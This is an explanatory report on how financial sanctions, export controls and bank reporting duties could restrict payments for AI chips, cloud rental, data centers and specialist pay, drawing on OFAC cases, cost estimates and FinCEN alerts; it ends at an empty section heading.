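# Financial sanctions on AI computing: chip purchases, cloud rental and data-center finance

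## What are financial sanctions, and how could they reach AI computing?

Financial sanctions are government orders that freeze a target's assets or bar people and banks from dealing with it. Governments impose them on companies, banks, named individuals and other states, for reasons such as wars, weapons programs and terrorism. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs them. Its main list had fewer than 1,000 entries in 2000 and now has nearly 20,000, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics research center at the University of Chicago.

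To enforce limits on AI as well, sanctions would need to target something that AI developers must pay for. The usual candidate is compute, meaning computing capacity for AI, whether a developer owns the chips or rents them by the hour. A developer can copy software and data at almost no cost, and a government would struggle to notice, but chips are harder to hide. The largest AI models run on many thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip most used for this work), which fill whole buildings, draw as much electricity as a city and cost billions of dollars. Few companies supply these chips. Nvidia sells the largest share, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced ones.

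An international agreement to restrict AI computing could cap the number of calculations used to train a single model, or the number of chips that one company or country may hold. It could also ban large new data centers whose operators refuse inspections, or require cloud companies to turn away certain customers. Someone has to pay for the chips, data centers and cloud services, so restricting payments might help enforce these limits. No such treaty is in force, so the evidence has to come from the effects of existing sanctions and export controls, often on gas buyers, equipment suppliers and banks. How well that evidence applies to AI is a matter of judgment.

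### How a dollar payment clears

American sanctions reach deals between foreigners mainly because of how banks move dollars. A bank in Baku or Minsk has no direct access to the US payment system, so it makes and receives dollar payments through a correspondent account, which is an account it holds at another bank. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *CPMI quantitative review of correspondent banking data*, most cross-border payments flow through networks of correspondent banks.

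The Becker Friedman Institute gives a worked example, in which a company in Azerbaijan buys fertilizer from a producer in Belarus and the invoice is in dollars. Neither company is American. The payment goes like this:

1. The buyer tells its Azerbaijani bank to pay, and the bank takes the money from the buyer's account.
2. The Azerbaijani bank has a dollar account at JPMorgan Chase. It sends JPMorgan an instruction, typically over SWIFT, a messaging network that links more than 11,000 financial institutions. SWIFT carries the message and no money.
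3. JPMorgan debits the Azerbaijani bank's account.
4. JPMorgan pays Citibank, where the Belarusian bank has its own dollar account. Both American banks hold accounts at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, so they settle by moving reserves from one to the other.
5. Citibank credits the Belarusian bank, which passes the money to the fertilizer producer.

US law applies from the third step until Citibank has made its credit. JPMorgan and Citibank must obey American orders whoever their customers are, and for a moment the money exists only as balances on their books. Although the two companies are foreign, the two American banks can therefore read the names on the payment and refuse or freeze it.

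Dollars can also move without passing through the United States. If both foreign banks keep dollar accounts at a third bank, say in Dubai, that bank can shift the balance on its own books. But chains outside the United States are slower and more expensive, as the Becker Friedman Institute explains. Each extra bank adds its own compliance checks and ties up money in advance, and without the Federal Reserve in the middle, the banks are exposed to one another's failure. The business is therefore concentrated, with ten banks accounting for 77% of the dollar network's connectivity, on a measure of how central each bank is. Among banks in emerging and developing economies that list any correspondents, 90% have one for dollars and 34% have one for yuan. The dollar's share of international trade finance is about 80%, according to Semafor's *Yuan's growing clout undermines Washington* (2026).

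That explains how Washington can give orders to JPMorgan. Punishing the foreign company takes a further legal step, which OFAC's *Enforcement Information for July 27, 2017* (2017) illustrates. TransTel, a Singaporean firm that installed telecommunications equipment, sent 104 dollar transfers from its account at a bank in Singapore to suppliers on energy projects in Iran. All of them passed through the United States. OFAC argued that TransTel had *caused* at least six financial institutions to export financial services from the United States to Iran, which the sanctions forbid. The firm paid about $12 million to settle, on transfers worth about $11.1 million.

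In a much larger case in May 2026, the Indian company Adani Enterprises agreed to pay $275 million over gas it had bought from a Dubai supplier. The papers listed the gas as Omani and Iraqi, but OFAC concluded that it was Iranian and that Adani had ignored the warning signs. American banks had processed 32 payments in dollars for the gas, worth about $192 million in total. The law firm Sidley's *Office of Foreign Assets Control Stresses Thorough U.S. Sanctions Diligence* (2026) points out that the currency was the only American link.

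Some lawyers think this goes too far. Under customary international law, a country needs a genuine connection to whatever it regulates. Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Paper on Currency-Based Jurisdiction in U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* (2026) argues that clearing a payment between two foreigners doesn't create that connection, because it has no substantial effect inside the United States. If so, the theory also has a problem under US law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions, covers only persons and property under US jurisdiction, and American courts try to read statutes so that they don't break international law. The same post reports a count by Christine Abely and Haley Anderson of 127 OFAC enforcement actions between 2017 and early 2025. Cases that relied at least partly on the dollar link made up a fifth of the actions and about 60%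 of the penalties. TransTel and Adani both settled, so no judge ruled on the theory in either case. For now, a foreign chip buyer who pays in dollars has to assume that OFAC's reading holds.

### What the different sanctions forbid

**Blocking sanctions** are the strictest American form. They freeze the target's property under US jurisdiction and bar US persons (citizens, residents, companies and anyone on US soil) from dealing with the target. If the fertilizer producer were under blocking sanctions, JPMorgan would have to hold the money in a frozen account instead of sending it back. If an AI developer were under them, no American company could sell it chips, rent it computing time or lend it money for a building without OFAC's permission.

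Blocking also extends to companies that blocked parties own. Under the 50 percent rule, a company counts as blocked if one or more blocked parties own at least half of it in total, directly or indirectly. Suppose one blocked investor owns 30% of a data-center company and another owns 25%. The company is blocked because their combined stake is 55%, even though its own name is on no list. If the smaller stake fell to 15%, the rule would no longer apply, even if the two investors made every decision. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a blocked person owns half of a parent company and the parent owns half of a subsidiary, the subsidiary counts as blocked, although the person's economic share in it is only a quarter.

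The rule is simple to apply but also easy to plan around. A developer that expects sanctions could move its data centers into a new company and keep only 49% of it. On March 31, 2026, OFAC issued guidance against such maneuvers, saying it would look past "sham transactions" to the practical and economic realities. It listed warning signs, such as a transfer to a close associate or one made shortly before the sanctions. The law firm Davis Polk reads this as a real change, because a blocked person's continuing influence over a company's assets may now be enough for sanctions to apply, whereas previously only ownership counted. The firm also complains that OFAC gives no example of how a bank could resolve a suspicion that a transfer was a sham. A bank that finances a data center with several layers of owners would therefore have good reason to worry.

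**Secondary sanctions** penalize foreign banks or firms for dealing with a target, even when the deal has no American link. For a bank, the usual penalty is losing its correspondent accounts with US banks. OFAC keeps a public list of foreign banks for which US banks may not open or maintain these accounts, or may do so only under strict conditions. Being on this list does not freeze a foreign bank's property, as OpenSanctions' *Correspondent Account or Payable-Through Account Sanctions List* notes. A yuan payment between two Chinese companies doesn't pass through US banks, but the bank handling it may be deterred by the risk of losing dollar business it depends on.

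Banks that the United States has sanctioned directly show how much a bank stands to lose. *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* (Matvos and Neiman, 2026) follows correspondent relationships through the wave of sanctions between 2021 and 2025. Among sanctioned banks that reported any correspondent, the share with one for dollars fell from 87% to 28%, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary. European and Asian banks, as well as American ones, dropped the sanctioned banks. Unsanctioned banks in Russia, Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Myanmar also lost connections to the dollar, euro and pound, probably because their correspondents feared being sanctioned next. In June 2026, an executive of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, complained that intermediary banks often reject payments without a detailed explanation (South China Morning Post, 2026).

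The criteria for the correspondent-account list concern North Korea, Iran, Russia and the Lebanese group Hizballah. A foreign bank doesn't meet them just by lending to an AI data center, so the U.S. government would have to write a new rule before it could list a bank for that reason alone.

**Securities-only sanctions** are far narrower. The main example bars Americans from buying publicly traded shares or bonds of companies that OFAC ties to China's military or surveillance industries, or funds that hold those securities. Nearly all other dealings with these companies remain legal, so they can still pay for servers in dollars. OFAC's *Chinese Military Companies Sanctions* confirms that Americans may trade goods and services with them, and that the 50 percent rule does not extend the ban to subsidiaries. A bank that receives a forbidden order rejects it but does not freeze any assets. Investors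 get a year to sell, and may keep their holdings after that.

On October 19, 2026, the US State Department imposed similar sanctions on Linwei Ding's AI startup, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and on the Beijing venture firm MiraclePlus and three of its investment vehicles. Ding, a former Google engineer, had stolen more than two thousand pages of Google's AI secrets and told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. Americans may not invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Beijing strongly opposed the sanctions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

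It is hard to see what computing these sanctions could have prevented. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, so the startup had already found its first backer in Beijing. The sanctions came more than two and a half years after Ding's arrest. They warn off other investors, which may have some value, and cut off a source of American money.

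### Export controls

Export controls are rules that require a government license to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Some controls depend on the item, such as an advanced chip, and others on the customer. The BIS Entity List names foreign parties, including companies and research institutions, to whom nobody may send specified items without a license. The requirement covers exports, shipments from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country, and it applies whenever a listed entity is a party to the transaction. For some listed companies, it also covers goods made outside the United States. Officials can add a party to the list only if they have reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that it threatens US national security or foreign policy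 interests.

Sanctions restrict money and dealings, while export controls restrict goods and technology. A company on the Entity List, an export-control list, may keep its dollar accounts and borrow from an American bank, because the listing doesn't freeze its assets. A company under blocking sanctions can't get even ordinary goods, such as office furniture, from an American supplier. Both regimes apply to compute, but sanctions cover cloud rental more clearly. Someone who rents time on a chip in another country never receives the chip, so a rule about shipping chips doesn't obviously apply to that customer, whereas a ban on dealing with the customer would.

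### Visible and interruptible

Financial sanctions could enforce a limit on AI if the payments are both visible and interruptible. A payment is *visible* if the authorities can learn its purpose in time to act. It is *interruptible* if they can stop it and the buyer has no easy substitute. Dollar transfers usually settle within a day, so the authorities have to learn the purpose quickly. Prosecutors may use records that surface two years later to convict a smuggler, but the chips will have been running in the meantime.

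The US government can know about a payment that no American bank can stop. Suppose MiraclePlus announced a further investment in Zhisuan and paid it in yuan from one Chinese bank account to another. The government would know the payer, the recipient and the purpose, but no American bank could stop the transfer.

TransTel's transfers had the opposite problem. American banks held the money and had a legal duty to stop it, but none of the 104 transfers mentioned Iran, an Iranian project or an Iranian company. TransTel had promised its Singapore bank in writing that it would not route Iranian business through the bank, but began doing so within two months. Payments for chips bought through a trading company with a bland name would look much like TransTel's.

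One bank's refusal to handle a payment may have little effect if the companies can use another bank. In February 2024, the Dubai gas supplier's bank stopped one of Adani's payments, citing an "internal policy". The supplier sent Adani the details of a new account at another Dubai bank and the names of employees to contact there, and Adani's purchases continued until June 2025.

Whole countries can look for substitutes too. In 2021, the dollar or the euro offered the shortest payment route from Belarusian banks to more than 80% of foreign financial institutions, and the yuan almost never did. By 2025, the dollar and the euro together offered the shortest route to fewer than half, and the yuan to about a fifth, more than the dollar alone. These figures, from a study by Matvos and Neiman as reported by the Becker Friedman Institute, describe the routes available to banks, not the amount of money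 sent. Outside the four heavily sanctioned economies, the yuan's share rose by only about one percentage point, so the shift has so far been a response to sanctions rather than a general move away from the dollar.

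## What does a large AI project pay for, and where does the money pass?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, broke down the 2025 spending of three AI developers and found that all three spent more on computing than on everything else combined. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent about $9.7 billion, roughly 70% of it on computing. Research and training accounted for $4.1 billion of the computing bill, and running the models for customers accounted for $2.7 billion. These figures are approximate because they rest on press reports of the company's own projections. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, had to publish accounts when they listed their shares. MiniMax spent 57% of its total on computing and 15% on staff in the first nine months of the year, while Z.ai spent 62% on computing and 23% on staff in the first six.

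Compute bills have grown quickly since then. Anthropic's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*) and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone (Epoch AI, *Leading AI companies*). Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for all of 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

Only a small part of this money pays for the training run that produces a finished model. Most research computing goes on experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs at about 10% of OpenAI's research computing bill in 2024, 12% of Z.ai's and 23% of MiniMax's. They estimated the cost of each run with a simple formula:

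cost = calculations ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The first division gives the number of chip-hours. The H800, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has a peak speed of 989 trillion calculations per second. Denain and Wu assumed that the main phase of training achieves 15% to 35% of that peak and that a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00. Under those assumptions, a run of 10^25 calculations could cost from about $12 million to $56 million. If a treaty capped the size of training runs, an investigator with the exact invoice could still be wrong about the number of calculations by a factor of four or five. The invoice would probably also cover months of other work.

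### The cost of a one-gigawatt data center

A gigawatt is about as much power as a million American homes use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of a data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of this, and the building, electrical and cooling equipment, construction labor and land account for the other $14 billion. Techflie (2025) reports that the investment research firm Bernstein estimated about $35 billion per gigawatt, with GPUs making up 39% of the total. The estimates may differ partly because they define a gigawatt differently. Cooling and other overheads add about 30% to the power that the servers draw, and Epoch AI's figure falls to about $30 billion per gigawatt when it is based on power for the whole site.

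Estimates of the hardware's share also differ, from 68% in Epoch AI's figures to around 80% in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). According to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, Bernstein attributes close to a third of the cost to mechanical and electrical systems, including about 6% for generators and turbines and 5% for transformers. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that networking added 23% to the cost of the chips. If that ratio still holds, the $30 billion splits into about $24 billion for chips and servers and $6 billion for networking.

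Electricity makes up only about 7% of the annual cost of a typical American center, according to a model by Epoch AI. Epoch AI assumes one gigawatt of computing equipment running at 71% of capacity, a further 14% for cooling and other overheads, and a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, which comes to about $590 million a year. The full annual cost is $8.5 billion, with the purchase of the servers and building spread over their useful lives. A company renting out the whole center would need to charge roughly that much each year to cover its costs.

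The table lists the payments for such a center, assuming it is in the United States. The chips and network could also serve a buyer elsewhere, and the table includes the differences.

| Item | Rough cost | Payee | Currency and number of payments | Wait before the compute is usable | Other possible suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $24 billion | Chip designers and server makers | Dollars; about 16 stages in one Anthropic deal | Short if a building is ready, but suppliers set the delivery times | Google, Amazon and AMD chips; Huawei for Chinese buyers |
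| Networking | $6 billion | Makers of switches and cables, sometimes the chip supplier | Dollars; usually alongside the servers | Same as the servers | Several equipment makers |
| Building, cooling and electrical equipment | $14 billion | Developers, contractors, equipment makers | Local currency for labor; many invoices, often behind one large loan | 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a gigawatt | Many builders, few sites with enough power |
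| Power | $0.6 billion a year | Utility or generating company | Local currency; regular bills, sometimes under contracts of up to 20 years | None once the site has a connection | On-site generators |
| Rented compute (instead of buying the items above) | $8.5 billion a year or more | Cloud company | Dollars for American providers; often monthly | Almost none if the chips are already running | Other cloud companies with spare capacity |
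| Staff | No fixed amount per gigawatt | Individual employees | Local currency every payday, plus shares | Depends on the work | Other specialists, though the best are scarce |

### How few payments make up the total

A deal for Anthropic shows how concentrated the chip money is. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a special-purpose vehicle (a company set up to own one project and borrow for it) that is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of TPUs, AI chips designed by Google. The vehicle leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders release the money as the racks arrive, in about 16 stages averaging $2.2 billion each, over a little more than a year.

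If the buyer of the $44 billion center also paid for its hardware in 16 equal stages, each payment would be about $1.9 billion, and together they would make up 68% of the center's cost. The 104 transfers in the TransTel case averaged about $107,000, so each hardware payment would be nearly 18,000 times as large. A bank would not process a payment of that size as routine business, and its staff could reasonably ask for the contract.

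Construction money is split across far more invoices, but it passes through a few organizations first. Five projects to construct buildings for Anthropic's computing borrowed $15.2 billion in total, averaging about $3 billion each. This money also often moves years before any chip is running. Investigators may not need to trace it to find a site, however, because large cooling systems are hard to hide and Epoch AI already tracks such sites with satellite images and building permits.

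Cloud rent is just as concentrated. Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). At least $389.9 billion, or about 82% of it, will go to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. If each of the four billed monthly, about four-fifths of the commitment would pass through 48 payments a year. The SpaceX rent alone is reportedly around $1.25 billion a month, according to The State of AI.

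These accounts come from a company with nothing to hide from US authorities. A buyer who expected sanctions would arrange its payments differently. A server built around Nvidia's H200 chip costs about $450,000, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. A buyer could in principle spread $30 billion over some 67,000 payments of that size, through as many trading companies as it could manage. Splitting the order would take time and attract attention, but it would avoid the obvious $2 billion transfer. Smaller developers wouldn't need to split their payments. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year, or about $12 million a month. It rents all of this computing from cloud companies, and when the cloud company is also Chinese, the payment can be made in yuan without passing through an American bank.

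Some of the largest sums may not pass through a bank, at least for a while. Anthropic can cover part of its chip rent by giving the chip company Broadcom notes, which are promises to pay later. The 9% interest on the notes is added to the debt rather than paid in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). A bank would have no transfer to screen until the notes fall due. Blocking sanctions would still prohibit Broadcom, as a US company, from accepting new notes, but its own lawyers would have to enforce the ban.

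The timing of a payment matters as much as its size. A company that buys chips pays much of the price around the time of delivery, so a government that acts quickly can stop the buyer from getting them. A company that rents chips typically starts paying when the equipment is ready for use. If a government froze the rent after that, the owner would still have the chips and could look for another tenant. About 70% of the value of Anthropic's seven main infrastructure contracts is non-cancellable, according to Tully, so Anthropic would still owe that money during a freeze.

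Some buyers of AI computing can switch suppliers more easily than others. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out GPUs, uses only Nvidia's because its customers' contracts require them. Its three largest suppliers accounted for 60% of its purchases in 2025, down from 90% in 2023, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. CoreWeave buys through individual purchase orders, with no long-term guarantee of supply, and warns investors that it may not find replacements in time. Anthropic can move work between Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips, but the software that makes this possible took "years of significant investment", according to its prospectus, quoted in Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). All four suppliers are American, so a developer under blocking sanctions would lose them together. A Chinese developer could use Huawei, although ChinaTalk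 calculates that a Chinese data center would get many fewer units for its money than an American one.

Dollar payments for hardware are therefore large, few and often made early enough to be blocked. Sanctions are weaker when buyers disguise who they are, when they pay in yuan, and when they rent chips, because it is hard to tell what a rented chip is being used for.

### Pay for AI specialists

Salaries have none of these advantages. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff in the first half of 2025, or about $12 million a month, and MiniMax spent about $5 million a month. Anthropic spent $2.9 billion in 2025 on staff and all other costs except compute. Each company divides its payroll among many people and usually pays them in local currency through domestic banks. A bank can see the employer, the employee and the amount, but not whether an engineer is training a frontier model or improving a shopping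 app, and the same engineer may do both in one week.

A signing bonus is easier to notice because it is a single large payment at the start of a job. But law firms, banks and sports teams also pay signing bonuses, so a large one shows only that the employer badly wanted to hire the person.

Shares are harder still to follow. No money moves when an employer grants them. The employee receives cash only on selling them, perhaps years later, and receives it from the buyer. These grants can be a large part of pay. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* attributes 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a model to research staff if shares are included, and 19% to 33% if they are not. Fortune (2026) expected that Anthropic's stock-market listing could make hundreds of its employees millionaires. A government that watched for those payments would find them after the employees had built the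 models.

### The Lieber case

The prosecution of Charles Lieber, a former chair of Harvard's chemistry department, gives some idea of what can be learned about secret pay from official records. In December 2021, a federal jury convicted him of lying to the authorities about his ties to Wuhan University of Technology and to the Thousand Talents Program, a Chinese state program for recruiting scientists. The jury also found that he had failed to report income from the Wuhan university, according to the IRS's *Harvard University professor convicted of making false statements and tax offenses* (2021).

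According to The Federalist, an American magazine, the university paid Lieber up to $50,000 a month, plus $150,000 for living expenses, and granted $1.5 million for a laboratory in Wuhan. He left the income off his 2013 and 2014 tax returns. The university also helped him open a Chinese bank account. He didn't report the account in 2014 or 2015, although it held more than $10,000, the level at which Americans must declare foreign accounts.

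The verdict came about seven years after the later of the two tax years, partly because tax returns and foreign-account reports depend on what the taxpayer chooses to disclose, and Lieber disclosed nothing. His omissions became evidence only once investigators had learned from other sources about the payments. His account was in China, where American banks couldn't monitor it, and the laboratory grant would have looked like ordinary research funding.

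The jury convicted Lieber of false statements and tax offenses; working for a Chinese university was not itself the crime. If he had reported all the income, the government would have known about the arrangement years earlier, but it would have needed another law to stop it. Lieber was a chemist, and a single case is little evidence of how often AI researchers take hidden pay. But it shows that a well-known scientist at an American university could keep such income off his tax returns for two consecutive years.

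### The US-persons rule of October 2022

US law restricts what citizens may do for some Chinese companies, and the restriction doesn't depend on tracing their pay. A rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in October 2022 requires US persons to have a license to support the development or production of certain advanced chips in China. This part of the rule took effect on October 12, according to EMSNow's *Pillsbury Law Group Analysis of Recent U.S. Commerce China-Related Export Controls*.

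BIS (Commerce) based this restriction on an older regulation that bars Americans from supporting foreign weapons of mass destruction and missiles. According to a law firm's note on JD Supra, the agency informed Americans that helping a Chinese plant make advanced chips could count as such support. Because the restriction applies to the person, an American engineer may need a license even if the tools, plant and employer are all foreign.

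Later guidance narrowed the rule. The restrictions it addresses don't cover work that isn't directly related to supplying or servicing specific items for advanced plants. Another note on JD Supra concludes that BIS (Commerce) did not intend to target Americans across the whole Chinese chip industry, but that this may give little comfort to those who work there. There seems to be no official count of the people who left their jobs because of the rule, so its effect on Chinese chipmakers' staffing is hard to measure. The rule concerns chip plants, and an American who trains AI models for a Chinese company isn't supporting chip production merely by doing so.

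Blocking sanctions on an AI developer would go further, since no US person could work for the company without permission from OFAC. Americans who have families, property or careers in the United States would probably resign, but the company could still pay everyone else in yuan. Stopping pay also can't undo what a specialist has already taught colleagues, whereas blocking a chip delivery denies the company all the computing that chip would have done. Pay is therefore a poor target by the two tests, because its purpose usually becomes visible late or never, and the authorities can reliably interrupt it only for people within their jurisdiction.

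### Chinese limits on the movement of AI staff

China's government also wants to control where AI expertise goes, so since early 2026 it has restricted foreign trips by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, cites a September Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval too, even for short trips. Officials reportedly plan to extend the restrictions to more people. Their worries about losing expertise had grown after Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later forced Meta to undo.

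New national rules took effect in China on September 15, 2026. They let authorities bar people from leaving the country if they are suspected of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security, according to ChinaTechNews's *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026).

Travel is easy to see and interrupt, because a border officer can check a passport against a list and stop the traveler on the spot. Travel limits have drawbacks for Beijing, though. Bloomberg's report suggests that ambitious specialists may now leave early in their careers, before anyone thinks of restricting them. The limits also can't prevent a specialist in Hangzhou from advising a foreign company by video call and perhaps being paid into an account abroad, as Lieber was.

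## What can banks see, and what must they do, when restricted chips are bought?

A bank has grounds to refuse a payment for smuggled chips only if it learns what the money is for. How much it learns depends mostly on how the buyer and seller agreed to pay, and under the usual arrangements it learns very little about the goods.

### What reaches the bank

In an ordinary wire transfer, the banks along the route pass on a short electronic message. Its purpose is to route money, so most of its fields identify people, banks and accounts.

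| Field | What it contains | Could it reveal a GPU purchase? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and date | A tracking number and the settlement date | No |
| Amount and currency | For example, $10 million | Only as a hint |
| Ordering customer | The payer's name, address and account | Yes, if the payer is a known AI company or is on a government list |
| Banks on the route | The payer's bank, the payee's bank and any in between | No, though an odd route may look suspicious |
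| Beneficiary customer | The payee's name, address and account | Yes, if the payee is a known maker of AI servers |
| Payment memo | Free text, traditionally up to 140 characters | Yes, if the payer names the goods |
| Purpose code | A broad category such as "goods", where a country requires one | Rarely |

No standard field in a bank transfer gives the chip model, the delivery address or the final user. The payee's name is probably the most useful clue, because few companies build servers around advanced chips, but a buyer can use a reseller that also sells laptops and printers. The memo could include the missing details, but the payer writes it, and many payers enter only an invoice number. US banks must pass on the payer's details for transfers of $3,000 or more. In November 2026 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) withdrew a plan to lower that threshold, according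 to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. A server purchase would be far above either threshold.

A letter of credit gives banks much more information. The buyer's bank promises to pay the seller once the seller presents certain documents, usually an invoice, a transport document and a packing list. Bank staff compare these documents with the terms of the credit before paying, so they may see a description of the servers in time to refuse payment. Banks may also hold contracts and end-use certificates, in which a buyer declares what it will do with the goods (FinCEN and BIS, *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2023). But banks check only the documents, not the goods, and a false invoice for servers would be no harder to write than the false papers in the Adani case.

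Most international trade is done on open account, without a letter of credit. The seller ships first, and the buyer pays the invoice weeks or months later. The bank only transfers the money and normally sees no invoice or shipping papers. By the time the payment reaches the bank, the buyer already has the chips, so blocking it would mainly hurt the seller. A seller that doesn't trust a new customer may ask for the money in advance. A bank could then still prevent the sale, but it would have only the short payment message to judge by.

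### Suspicious activity reports

A US bank must file a confidential suspicious activity report with FinCEN when it suspects, or has reason to suspect, that a payment serves a crime, including evasion of sanctions or export controls. The duty generally starts at $5,000. The bank has 30 days to file after it notices the suspicious facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect.

Filing a report doesn't stop the payment, which may have cleared weeks earlier. The bank isn't allowed to tell the customer that it has filed. But FinCEN and the banking regulators confirmed in September 2026 that it may ask what a payment is for, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

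Banks and other firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, or about 13,000 a day, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). FBI investigations that year led to indictments of 4,727 people whom the bureau could link to these reports or to other filings under the same law, such as those on large cash transactions. At the criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service, 88.6% of the investigations opened that year had at least one such filing about the main subject, but only 11.7% of investigations had started from one. These figures are not specific to chips, but they suggest that the filings help investigators build cases far more often than they help them discover new ones.

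### The joint alerts and their key terms

FinCEN and the Commerce Department's BIS first asked banks to look for export-control evasion in June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and issued a second alert in May 2023. Banks were to include a code called a key term, FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS, in their reports so that investigators could find the relevant ones among millions.

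Between June 28, 2022 and July 12, 2023, FinCEN received 333 reports that cited these alerts, 96% of them from US banks and similar deposit-taking institutions. That is about one in every 14,000 suspicious activity reports filed at the time. Some of the 333 reports concerned transactions dating back to April 2016. According to FinCEN, the reports covered almost $1 billion in suspicious activity, and most of the companies in them had links to the electronics industry. Firms in third countries appeared to be buying American goods for Russian users. Chip smugglers use intermediaries in the same way, so banks can recognize the pattern, at least when they review past payments.

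Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at the Commerce Department's BIS, said the agency had used the reports to open investigations and add companies to the Entity List. Some of the reports showed American goods going directly to military-related users in Russia, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New Joint Alert With FinCEN Will Result in More Export Enforcement Leads*. Neither BIS nor FinCEN seems to have published how many cases resulted.

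On November 6, 2023, FinCEN and the Commerce Department's BIS introduced a second key term, FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT, for evasion anywhere else in the world. In their notice, they ask banks to review any description they have of the goods, and they name AI chips and GPUs among the technologies to scrutinize. They also list 13 warning signs. Some concern the customer, such as a company with little or no web presence, or one whose business doesn't fit the goods. Others concern the deal, such as a letter of credit under which the goods go to the issuing bank and no document names the real user. The agencies add that no single financial sign necessarily proves wrongdoing.

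There seems to be no public count of reports under the 2023 term. None of FinCEN's 12 alerts, advisories and similar publications in fiscal 2025 was about chips; their subjects included cartels, fentanyl, Iranian oil and fraud. In May 2026, FinCEN issued an alert about front companies and procurement networks that serve Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to the law firm Willkie (2026).

### General Prohibition Ten

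Besides reporting suspicious deals to the government, a bank must comply with General Prohibition Ten of the US export regulations. This rule bars anyone from selling, buying, transporting, financing or otherwise servicing an item covered by the regulations, knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. It applies equally to banks in Kuala Lumpur and New York, because it depends on the item, not the bank's nationality.

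"Knowledge" here includes awareness that something is highly probable, not only certainty. Officials may infer that awareness if a bank consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. In October 2024, BIS (Commerce) explained to banks how it would apply this standard (*Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions*, 2024). The law firm Paul, Weiss thinks this was the first formal sign that the agency might act against banks directly.

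The agency recommends that a bank check customers against its lists when they open an account and regularly afterwards. The bank doesn't have to turn away a customer that matches, but it should find out whether the customer trades in controlled goods and, if so, ask the customer to certify that it has proper controls.

Checks on live payments are much narrower. BIS (Commerce) recommends them for cross-border payments and others likely to involve exports, and only against certain names: people banned from exporting, certain military-intelligence bodies, and parts of the Entity List, including entries subject to special rules on foreign-made goods. The bank need not ask for names it doesn't already have. For sanctions, by contrast, regulators generally expect banks to screen payments as they happen, according to Crowell & Moring's *New BIS Guidance Continues Trend of Enhanced EAR Compliance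 Expectations* (2024).

Most of the work therefore comes after the payment. The agency singles out four warning signs that may amount to knowledge if the bank can't explain them:

- The customer refuses to give details of the end user, the intended use or the company's owners.
- A party's name matches or resembles one on a restricted list.
- A party shares premises with a company on the Entity List or OFAC's main list, or uses an address that the agency has identified as high-risk.
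- The payment was due to come from a country of concern, but at the last minute comes through a different country or company.

Suppose a bank notices in March that a customer who paid for servers in February has the same address as a company on the Entity List. The bank isn't automatically liable for the February payment, and if the customer is a smuggler, that first shipment may well get through. The bank should ask for an explanation, such as a copy of the export license or evidence that the goods didn't need one. If it gets no good answer and handles another payment in April, the agency may treat the bank as having known about any violation that the April payment financed.

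After a bank files a suspicious activity report, BIS (Commerce) may give it enough information to know that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur. The bank must then stop servicing those exports and may have to close the account. This lets officials cut off a particular buyer at that bank without imposing sanctions, but the buyer may find another bank, as Adani's gas supplier did in Dubai.

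The maximum civil penalty is now about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026). For a $10 million payment, the limit would be $20 million.

### The warnings about AI chips in 2025 and 2026

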